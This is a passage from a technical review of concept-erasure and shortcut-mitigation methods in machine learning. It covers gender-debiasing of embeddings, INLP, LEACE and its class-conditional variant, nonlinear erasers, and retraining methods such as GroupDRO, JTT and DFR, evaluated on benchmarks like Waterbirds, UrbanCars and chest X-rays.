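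Zhao and colleagues had already used word embeddings to train a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. They compared its accuracy on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and on the same sentences with the pronouns' genders swapped. The gap was 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe, 15.7 with the projection method and 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate. Removing the direction roughly halved the gap, so on this task it did much more than hide the bias. The remaining gap could come from associations still present between words or from the text used to train the coreference system.

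The same projection method widened the gender gap in accuracy on another task. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained networks to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they compared the share of men and the share of women that the network classified correctly. The average gap between these shares rose from 0.091 with ordinary GloVe embeddings to 0.119 with the debiased version.

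Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that their varied projections on the gender direction obscure the signal from words like "he" and "she". Standard debiasing removes this noise but leaves the gendered words unchanged, so their signal becomes clearer. When the researchers removed the gender direction from every word, including the pronouns, the gap fell to 0.069 and accuracy stayed almost the same. A probe could predict gender from the network's final representation 86% of the time without debiasing, 88% after standard debiasing and 66% after the stronger version.

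This is close to substitution, but the proxy is probably the pronouns rather than the stereotyped neighbours that worried Gonen and Goldberg. Prost and colleagues didn't test this by editing the pronouns, so the change in weight is an inference.

Other researchers have asked whether bias scores for embeddings predict bias in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) increased and decreased the bias in many embeddings, then trained coreference and hate-speech systems on them. They scored the embeddings with WEAT, which measures how much closer one set of words is to male terms than another set is. To change the bias, they chose methods that, unlike projection, move words to new neighbourhoods. They still found no correlation between WEAT scores and application bias that held across tasks and languages.

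Part of the problem was that the word lists didn't match. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues scored the embeddings using words for subjects such as mathematics and arts, but the coreference test was about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, took the lists from the downstream test. Across 45 embeddings, the correlation between WEAT and coreference bias was between 0.83 and 0.91. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, it was still only between −0.14 and 0.33. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system's F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) was about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences.

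Recent studies of larger models also disagree, possibly because some tasks use an embedding's similarities much more directly than others. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied models that place images and text in a shared embedding, and found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embedding and bias in which images or sentences the models retrieved. We would expect a strong correlation here, because retrieval ranks items by similarity in that same embedding, with no further training.

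Such associations are less directly connected to decisions based on explicit evidence. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, using prompts rather than measuring embeddings. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but the surname made almost no difference when the model scored otherwise identical applicants. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on decisions was 0.2, though this estimate is very imprecise with so few models.

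In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) found that gender can also be predicted from CVs after explicit gender words are removed. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs, balanced by gender, and nine embedding models. After they removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, classifiers that also received other CV data could still predict gender with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, down from at least 96.9%. Training the scoring model to suppress gender improved fairness mainly on the original biographies, so the remaining cues may have had less influence on the scores than the explicit words did.

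Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) provide the clearest evidence that a downstream model can use leftover information, in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, and measured bias as the correlation across occupations between the gender gap in accuracy and the share of women. The correlation was 0.76 with ordinary training, and fell to 0.32 when they dropped examples until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. But gender was still about as easy to extract from the model's internal representation as before, and when they retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

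The difference between the true occupations of men and women who received the same prediction barely rebounded. It had fallen from 9.45 to 1.22, and retraining raised it only to 1.32. Removing names and gendered words from the training text produced the opposite pattern on the main measure. It made gender much harder to extract, but the correlation was 0.70 before retraining and 0.71 after.

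## Erasing a concept from a network's internal representation

Some erasure methods use labelled examples to learn what to remove. Besides word embeddings, researchers often apply these methods to the vector that a large network computes for a whole text or image, then feed the edited vector to a simple classifier.

### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). It begins by training a linear classifier to predict the concept. If the concept has two values, the classifier has a weight vector $w$ and uses only the part of each representation $x$ that lies along $w$. INLP subtracts that part:

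$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every example, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. The vectors for which the sum is zero form the classifier's null space. Other directions may still carry information about the concept, so INLP trains a new classifier on the edited representations and removes its direction too. INLP repeats this until no linear classifier predicts the concept better than always guessing its most common value.

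Learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. On GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier could initially separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Removing ten directions based on pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered its accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4% and 35 rounds to 49.3%. After INLP, the words also no longer formed the male and female clusters found in Gonen and Goldberg's test. However, the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network could still recover the words' gender bias 85.0% of the time.

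Each round removes a dimension, which can lower accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the 768-number representations that the language model BERT computed for biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

INLP lowered accuracy more when the concept strongly predicted the label. In an experiment on classifying the sentiment of tweets, the concept was the author's race, inferred from dialect. When race and sentiment were independent, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Losing the shortcut could explain part of that drop, but 67% is also below the 76% that the model reached when race did not predict sentiment, so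 INLP probably removed some task information as well.

### LEACE

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection based on the groups' means. The single projection was about as effective at keeping linear classifiers from recovering the concept, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

*LEACE* explains why this is possible. It proves that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if its mean is the same for every value of the concept. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average representation, so if those averages are equal, its average output is the same for every group. Any variation around that output can only increase a convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, so the best linear predictor gives the same output for everyone.

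The LEACE method equalises the means with this edit:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the representations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, then rescales the result so every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. The projection $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the concept. The formula then converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it from $x$. This edit changes the representations less, on average, than any other edit that equalises the means using a linear map plus a constant.

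LEACE removes only one dimension to erase a concept with two values. In an experiment with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a classifier could still predict the parts of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

Researchers used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. With the existing profession classifier, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gender gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction.

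This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee is about the difference between all the men and all the women, while the gap is between men and women in the same profession.

### A representation can be guarded and still reveal the concept

An example shows how these comparisons can give different results. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a task label $W$ and a concept $Z$, each either 0 or 1. $Z$ is 1 half the time. $W$ is 1 in 80% of cases with $Z=1$ and 20% of cases with $Z=0$.

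The mean of $W$ is therefore 0.6 higher when $Z=1$. LEACE cancels this difference by subtracting $0.6Z$ from the first coordinate, and it makes the second coordinate constant. Apart from constants, only $W-0.6Z$ remains.

| $W$ | $Z$ | Share of cases | $W-0.6Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |

The mean of the remaining coordinate is 0.2 for both values of $Z$, so the representation is linearly guarded. Yet anyone who knows the label $W$ can determine $Z$ exactly from the coordinate. When $W=1$, the coordinate is 0.4 if $Z=1$ and 1 if $Z=0$. When $W=0$, it is −0.6 if $Z=1$ and 0 if $Z=0$.

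Erasing a concept can also make a classifier rely on it. Suppose a classifier used only the first coordinate, so changing $Z$ did not affect its score. After the edit, changing $Z$ from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 0.6. The scores of the two most common kinds of case, in which $W$ and $Z$ agree, were 1 apart before the edit and are 0.4 apart after it. A threshold of 0.2 still classifies every case correctly, but in a noisier representation the scores of many of these common cases would overlap.

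He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the label and the concept are correlated. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the probability that $W=1$ when $Z=1$ and the probability that $W=1$ when $Z=0$, which is 0.6 in the example. Suppose that a linear score is $d$ higher on average when $W=1$, and that within each label its average doesn't depend on $Z$. Its average must then differ between the two values of $Z$ by

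$$\beta d$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, then $d$ must be zero, and the score can't help with the task. An eraser that equalises the overall means must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave a linear trace of the concept within at least one label.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be recoverable among nurses even if it wasn't recoverable overall. To reduce this problem in their experiments on tweets and biographies, they trained each INLP classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class.

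He and colleagues apply the same idea to LEACE. Their version, TC-LEACE, calculates how the representation covaries with the concept within each label, then removes the resulting one or two directions. In the example, it would leave only information about $W$. An observer could still use $W$ to guess $Z$ correctly 80% of the time, but would learn nothing more about $Z$. However, the representation's overall mean would still differ between values of the concept, so it is no longer linearly guarded in the usual sense.

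### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, using one attribute as the task and the other as the concept. Of these, 85 had enough images of every combination. They used AUC to measure how well the concept could be detected. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so chance is 0.5.

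After LEACE, detectors that also received the task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 within each label on new images, depending on which of four image models had produced the representations. Some of these detectors were small neural networks. The detectors kept at least 91.5% of their original advantage over chance.

Most of this leakage was nonlinear, which LEACE isn't designed to prevent. For the image model CLIP, a linear detector given the task label averaged 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the third of pairs with the strongest correlations. The incompatibility theorem explains only the linear leakage.

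The correlation was much stronger in the chest-tube study, which used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 11% of those without. The table shows AUCs on held-out images, using representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues trained new detectors and task classifiers after each edit.

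| What the classifier detects | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube, linear classifier | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
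| Pneumothorax without a tube, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

The last two rows compare images of pneumothorax with images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. Before LEACE, a tube made pneumothorax easier to detect, as we would expect if the tube were a shortcut, but afterward a tube made it much harder to detect. The new linear classifier still depended on the tube, but in the opposite direction, as in the small example.

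TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss without making tubes noticeably easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE still looks better in an audit that ignores the diagnosis, because detectors given only the edited representation found tubes with an AUC of 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after TC-LEACE. But the diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUC of 0.886. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis is more useful for removing a shortcut, since a good classifier should treat them alike whether or not they have a tube.

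TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong correlation and enough data. Across all the CelebA pairs, its benefit for the task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the X-ray study, it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. It also requires labels for both the task and the concept.

He and colleagues also tested an existing defence for medical images that subtracts the overall mean difference associated with the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made tubes easier for a neural network to detect than in the unedited representations, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model.

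### Why a probe for the concept also finds the task

INLP has an additional problem because it relies on a trained probe to locate the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe can use task features even when the concept has its own coordinates and those coordinates alone predict it perfectly.

The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which use the boundary with the widest gap between it and the nearest examples. If the task features also separate the concept's values among those nearest examples, giving them some weight widens the gap. The probe therefore uses the task features, even though it could predict the concept with 100% accuracy without them.

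To see what happens next, suppose that $m$ is a task feature and $p$ is a concept feature, and that the probe gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. One round of INLP changes the task feature to

$$m' = m - 0.6(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m - 0.48p$$

A profession classifier that used only $m$ now also depends on $p$. For someone with $m=0.5$ and $p=1$, the classifier's input changes from 0.5 to −0.16, which reverses the prediction if the threshold is zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this mixing. Further rounds remove more directions and can eventually destroy all the information in the representation.

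Their experiment with negation words was one of four, all of which started with a classifier that did not use the concept. They kept the task classifier frozen and varied how strongly the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for removal. They also compared ordinary training with adversarial removal, which trains a network to do the task while making a probe for the concept fail. The last column uses their spuriousness score, which is zero for a clean model.

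| Dataset | Task | Concept | Clean classifier after INLP, with correlated data | Spuriousness after adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Detect contradiction | Negation words | Random guessing | Lower than with ordinary training, but well above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Detect mentions of other users | Author's gender | Below 60% accuracy | No significant reduction |
| Twitter-AAE | Classify sentiment | Author's race | Below 60% accuracy | No significant reduction |
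| Synthetic text | Detect number words | Sentence length | Random guessing | Above zero, compared with zero for ordinary training |

Adversarial removal could also damage a clean model. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to one, the model's spuriousness score began to rise after six rounds of training.

Kumar and colleagues' INLP results apply to many rounds with a frozen classifier, so they don't mean that INLP always destroys a model's ability to do its task. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the final classifier and lost less than six percentage points of accuracy on the biographies, even with 300 INLP classifiers. But the frozen case is relevant to interpretability. In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept from a network and treat a fall in performance as evidence that the network was using it. Kumar and colleagues show that performance can fall even when the network wasn't using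 the concept.

More precise erasure reduces this problem. *LEACE* reports the effect of erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the LEACE method, and to 3.24 with an older linear method, SAL. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on directions related to parts of speech, but using SAL alone would have greatly overestimated the effect of erasing them.

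Kumar and colleagues propose checking that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the concept. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it would fail this check in the example with $W-0.6Z$. TC-LEACE would pass because it leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

### Classifiers with two classes and with many

Linear guardedness limits what a predictor can learn about a concept directly from a representation. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the concept could still be recovered from the predictions of a classifier trained for another task.

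For tasks with two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a limit on how much a linear task classifier's predictions can reveal about the concept. Suppose that each of the concept's two values covers half the examples, and that no linear classifier can predict the concept with an accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above 50%. The task classifier's share of positive predictions can then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the groups with each value. If the difference were larger, its predictions could be used to predict the concept more accurately than the assumption allows. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a similar result for log loss, using simplified models that can express only two levels of confidence.

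LEACE doesn't guarantee that the accuracy assumption holds, because it protects only against linear predictors scored by a convex loss, and counting correct answers isn't convex. In the example with $W-0.6Z$, a logistic regression for $Z$ would learn a weight of zero and give everyone a probability of 50%. But a rule that predicts $Z=1$ whenever the coordinate is above 0.2 is right 80% of the time, because it recovers $W$.

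With more than two classes, the predictions can leak the concept completely. For example, suppose four equal clusters of points lie one in each quadrant of a graph, and the concept is 1 in the top-right and bottom-left clusters and 0 in the other two. The points with concept 1 have the same mean as those with concept 0, so the data are linearly guarded. A four-class classifier can still learn to predict the quadrant, which reveals the concept exactly. This is possible because the classifier picks the highest of four linear scores, and that step is nonlinear.

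Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT representations of biographies, after erasing gender with another linear method. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked little about gender. With four to eight classes, some classifiers' labels revealed almost all of it. The researchers had trained these classifiers specifically to expose gender, so the experiment shows that such leakage is possible but doesn't measure how much an ordinary profession classifier would leak. Such leakage may have contributed to the larger gap when the LEACE researchers refitted their profession classifier.

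### What nonlinear erasers add

Nonlinear erasers try to make the representation statistically independent of the concept, so that no predictor can recover the concept from it. The LEACE paper conjectures that this is generally intractable without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to erase concepts using a measure of dependence called HSIC. Covariance detects only linear relationships, so HSIC in effect checks the covariance between many smooth functions of the representation and functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

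Obliviator trains a series of small networks to reduce the statistical dependence, measured by HSIC, between the representation and the concept. The training also rewards dependence on the original representation and, if available, the task labels. On three standard datasets, neural-network probes predicted the erased concept with near-chance accuracy. With the best of the earlier methods, their accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

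*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a simpler edit, a single linear projection trained to match the groups' whole distributions instead of just their means. Users choose how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information in the representation.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) provide a stronger theoretical guarantee in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder network produces the erased representation, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct the original from that representation and the value of the concept. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between the erased representation and the concept. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the erased representation contains no information about the concept and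 preserves everything else.

The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the concept. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach perfect reconstruction or zero dependence. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of the independence assumption caused only small losses in performance.

The table shows their results on the biographies. In each row, the methods had reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about the same level, which for BERT was roughly chance. The two Obliviator figures are approximate and cover its versions with and without profession labels. Simai and colleagues' method did not use profession labels during erasure.

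| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

For comparison, the profession classifier in the LEACE experiment reached 79.3% accuracy on unedited BERT representations. The experiments used different classifiers, but this suggests that nearly complete erasure lowers accuracy by roughly five percentage points with the newer method and around 20 with Obliviator.

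The loss of accuracy from erasing a concept also depends on the data and the model. Akbari and colleagues found that the loss grew as they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in a set of tweets. It was usually smaller for representations from more capable language models. Given profession labels, Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy. They conclude that the loss depends partly on how a particular model represents the two concepts, not only on how the concepts are related in the world.

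Even perfect nonlinear erasure of a concept conflicts with keeping information about a correlated task. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if a representation is independent of the concept but still informative about a correlated label, it must reveal something about the concept among examples with the same label. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no method can perfectly erase a concept and perfectly preserve the information entangled with it, and say that concept erasure does not guarantee fairness. A shortcut is by definition correlated with the label in training, so their independence assumption fails when the concept to be erased is a shortcut.

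These guarantees also cover only the labelled concept. Suppose some of the X-rays carried a scanner mark that also predicted pneumothorax but was unrelated to chest tubes. The method of Simai and colleagues would favour preserving the mark, because the decoder would need it to reconstruct the original representation. The version of Obliviator that uses task labels would favour it further, because its training rewards keeping any information that predicts the label. A pneumothorax classifier refitted after the chest-tube concept was erased could then give the mark more weight than before.

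## Retraining image classifiers on balanced groups: one cue, then two

Researchers can use image datasets to test directly whether a classifier would start relying on another cue, like the scanner mark. They can paste two known cues into the same pictures, correct for only one, and measure how the classifier's reliance on the other changes. The usual benchmarks for retraining methods have only one cue, though, and the methods do fairly well on them.

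### Three ways to retrain

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, so it pays little attention to a group with 56 images out of 4,795. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network using the weighted loss. This requires a group label for every training image.

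Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training images. It trains a network briefly and records which training images the network gets wrong. If the network has mostly learned the background, these will mostly be birds on unusual backgrounds. JTT then trains a second network from scratch, counting each recorded image many times. JTT still uses a validation set with group labels to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first network.

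The third method is deep feature reweighting (DFR), described earlier, which refits only the last layer of an ordinary network on group-balanced, held-out images.

### Waterbirds: one cue

Alavi ran all three methods on Waterbirds using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The last column shows the percentage of predictions that changed when Alavi swapped the background and kept the bird.

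| Method | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by a background swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.7 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 95.9 | 74.1 | 13.1 |
| JTT | 97.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 94.1 | 80.6 | 12.9 |
| GroupDRO | 97.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 9.6 |
| DFR | 94.2 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 8.4 |

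All three methods raised worst-group accuracy, but none of them stopped the network from using the background. This is clearest with JTT, which raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points, yet swapping the background changed almost as many predictions as before, and accuracy fell for landbirds on water. DFR nearly equalised accuracy across the four groups, partly because accuracy fell 5.5 points for landbirds on land, and swapping the background still changed 8.4% of its predictions.

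*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists higher worst-group accuracies for some of these methods, with 86.7% for JTT, 91.4% for GroupDRO and 92.9% for DFR. The difference may be because Alavi used one optimiser for every method and always used the model from the final epoch (pass through the training data). JTT seems especially sensitive to such choices. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% in the same list but 49.8% in Alavi's runs.

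### A network can know the bird and still read the background

DFR changes only the last layer. If the frozen earlier layers had encoded only the background, no last layer could have classified 93% of waterbirds on land correctly. Those earlier layers must already have encoded information about the bird, and the original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Suppose, for example, that the last layer receives two numbers, each +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. One comes from the bird and is correct for 90% of training images. The other comes from the background and is correct for 95%. If their errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, logistic regression gives the bird a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and the background a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, so the background determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. On balanced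 data, the background is correct only half the time, so its weight becomes $\ln 1 = 0$. The refitted layer then uses only the bird and is correct 90% of the time in every group.

This kind of retraining can be done without group labels. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) picked out images whose features were closer to the average for the wrong class than to the average for their own. These were probably the birds on unusual backgrounds. Refitting the classifier on a balanced mix of these and more typical images, with the features unchanged, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.9%.

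The method fails if the network never learned the core feature. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small images with four strong shortcuts. Retraining only its last layer on images with the shortcuts randomised gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The bird networks had an advantage because they had already learned useful features from ImageNet.

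A correction at the last layer may also come too late to separate the cue from everything else. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of images, one with a cue and one without. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little of it in later layers. By then, the cue's influence had spread beyond its original location. This could be one reason background swaps still affect a model after DFR.

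### UrbanCars: two cues

In Waterbirds, a network that stops using the background has little left to use except the bird. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, the dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, to include a second cue that the network could use instead. Each image has a car in the centre, a background scene and a second object on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, while country ones include forest roads and field roads. The second object might be a fire hydrant or stop sign for the urban type, and a cow or horse for the country type.

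The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images. The two cues are independent for a given type of car, so both match in 90.25% of images, only the object or only the background in 4.75% each, and neither in 0.25%. In the validation and test sets, each cue matches half the time, so neither helps predict the label.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images in which neither cue matches, so Li and colleagues also report three gaps. Each gap is the drop from average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, to accuracy on one group of images. The background gap uses images where only the background is unusual, the object gap uses images where only the object is unusual, and the joint gap uses images where both are.

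With ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.6%. The background gap was 15.3 points, the object gap 11.2 and the joint gap 69.2. So the network classified only 28.4% of images correctly when both cues were misleading, much worse than guessing. The joint gap is far larger than the other two combined because, when only one cue misleads, the other still points to the right answer.

### Correcting for one of the two cues

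Li and colleagues then retrained the network using labels for the background only, the object only, or both. Besides GroupDRO and DFR, they tried subsampling, which discards images until all groups are the same size, and domain-independent training, which fits a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue. Each table cell gives the background, object and joint gaps, in that order. A negative number means accuracy was above the average.

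| Method | Background labels only | Object labels only | Labels for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 / 11.3 / 68.5 | 15.4 / 11.0 / 68.8 | 15.3 / 11.2 / 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 4.2 / 26.9 / 56.5 | 31.4 / 0.5 / 54.9 | 10.9 / 3.6 / 16.4 |
| Domain-independent training | −2.2 / 27.0 / 25.2 | 36.1 / −2.8 / 35.8 | 2.2 / 1.0 / −0.4 |
| Subsampling | −1.3 / 36.4 / 35.8 | 60.2 / −2.5 / 62.4 | 4.7 / 0.3 / 6.3 |
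| DFR | 9.8 / 13.6 / 58.9 | 19.1 / 8.6 / 64.9 | 10.7 / 6.9 / 45.2 |

(Ordinary training has slightly different results in each column because Li and colleagues used the available labels to decide when to stop training.)

With background labels, every method narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap. The object gap rose from 11.3 points to 26.9 with GroupDRO, 36.4 with subsampling and 13.6 with DFR. With object labels, the object gap narrowed and the background gap widened, reaching 60.2 points with subsampling. Balancing the background leaves the object just as useful for predicting the label, because the two cues are independent within each type of car. The object still matches the label in 95% of the balanced data.

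DFR, the only one of these methods that didn't retrain the whole network, had the smallest side effect, but it also did the least to correct the model's reliance on the labelled cue.

Using labels for both cues narrowed all three gaps with every method. Subsampling reduced average accuracy the most, to 71.1%, because it has to shrink every group to the size of the rarest one, which leaves about 1% of the training images.

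The joint gap shrank in all eight runs, even with labels for only one cue. GroupDRO with background labels raised accuracy from 29.3% to 39.5% in the worst case, images where both cues were misleading, but lowered it from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object was misleading.

Whether that improves overall accuracy depends on how common each kind of image is in use. If all four combinations of cues are equally common, as in the test set, Li and colleagues' figures imply that GroupDRO with background labels was about 75% accurate, the same as ordinary training, so it shifted errors between kinds of images without reducing the overall error rate. Domain-independent training with background labels did better, at about 83%. Subsampling with object labels lowered accuracy from about 74% to 64%.

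Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps as greater reliance on the unlabelled cue, but their figures support this only in part. The object gap covers only images where the background points to the right answer. Averaged over these images and those with a misleading background, an unusual object lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 33 points. After retraining with background labels, the drop was about 41 points for GroupDRO and 38 for subsampling, but 32 for DFR and 28 for domain-independent training. With domain-independent training, the object gap more than doubled even though the object's average effect on accuracy fell.

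The clearest sign of substitution came from subsampling with object labels, where the background's average effect on accuracy rose from about 37 points to 64. These effects are not weights, so they are only a rough guide to what the networks relied on.

### Guessing the cue from early training

Labels for every cue are rare outside purpose-built datasets. JTT and similar methods try to do without them by using the mistakes of a partly trained network. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long the network had trained before the researchers recorded its mistakes.

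Li and colleagues tracked how often an ordinary network's predictions agreed with each cue on the balanced validation set. After one epoch, the predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The network learned the background first and the object slightly later.

After one epoch, the network's mistakes are mostly images with unusual backgrounds. JTT gives these images more weight, which weakens the link between background and label. But the object still matches the car in 95% of images with an unusual background, so it remains as predictive as before. A single set of mistakes mostly reveals whichever cue the network is using most at the time.

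The gap that shrank changed accordingly. When EIIL, the method that infers environments from a biased model, used a network trained for one epoch, the background gap fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points and the object gap rose from 11.2 to 24.7. With two epochs, the object gap fell to 6.8 and the background gap rose to 21.5. JTT's background and object gaps were 8.1 and 13.3 points with one epoch, and 23.3 and 5.3 with two. All four runs still narrowed the joint gap, to between 40 and 52 points.

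JTT had the same kind of trade-off on Alavi's version of Waterbirds, which has both a background and a watermark as cues. It raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.7% where only the background was misleading, but lowered it from 97.3% to 86.6% where only the watermark was. Where both were misleading, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%.

Methods that don't try to find a shortcut had mixed results on UrbanCars. CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training image into another, narrowed the object gap to 4.8 points but tripled the background gap to 45.0. It also widened the joint gap to 86.5, so here the worst group did worse too. Spectral decoupling, which discourages a network from making very confident predictions, narrowed the object gap to 3.6 and the joint gap to 36.1 without widening the background gap. On this dataset, then, reducing reliance on one cue often increases reliance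 on the other, but not always.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for multiple shortcuts in ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They found a new one in the carton class, where many training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has a watermark, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of images overall.

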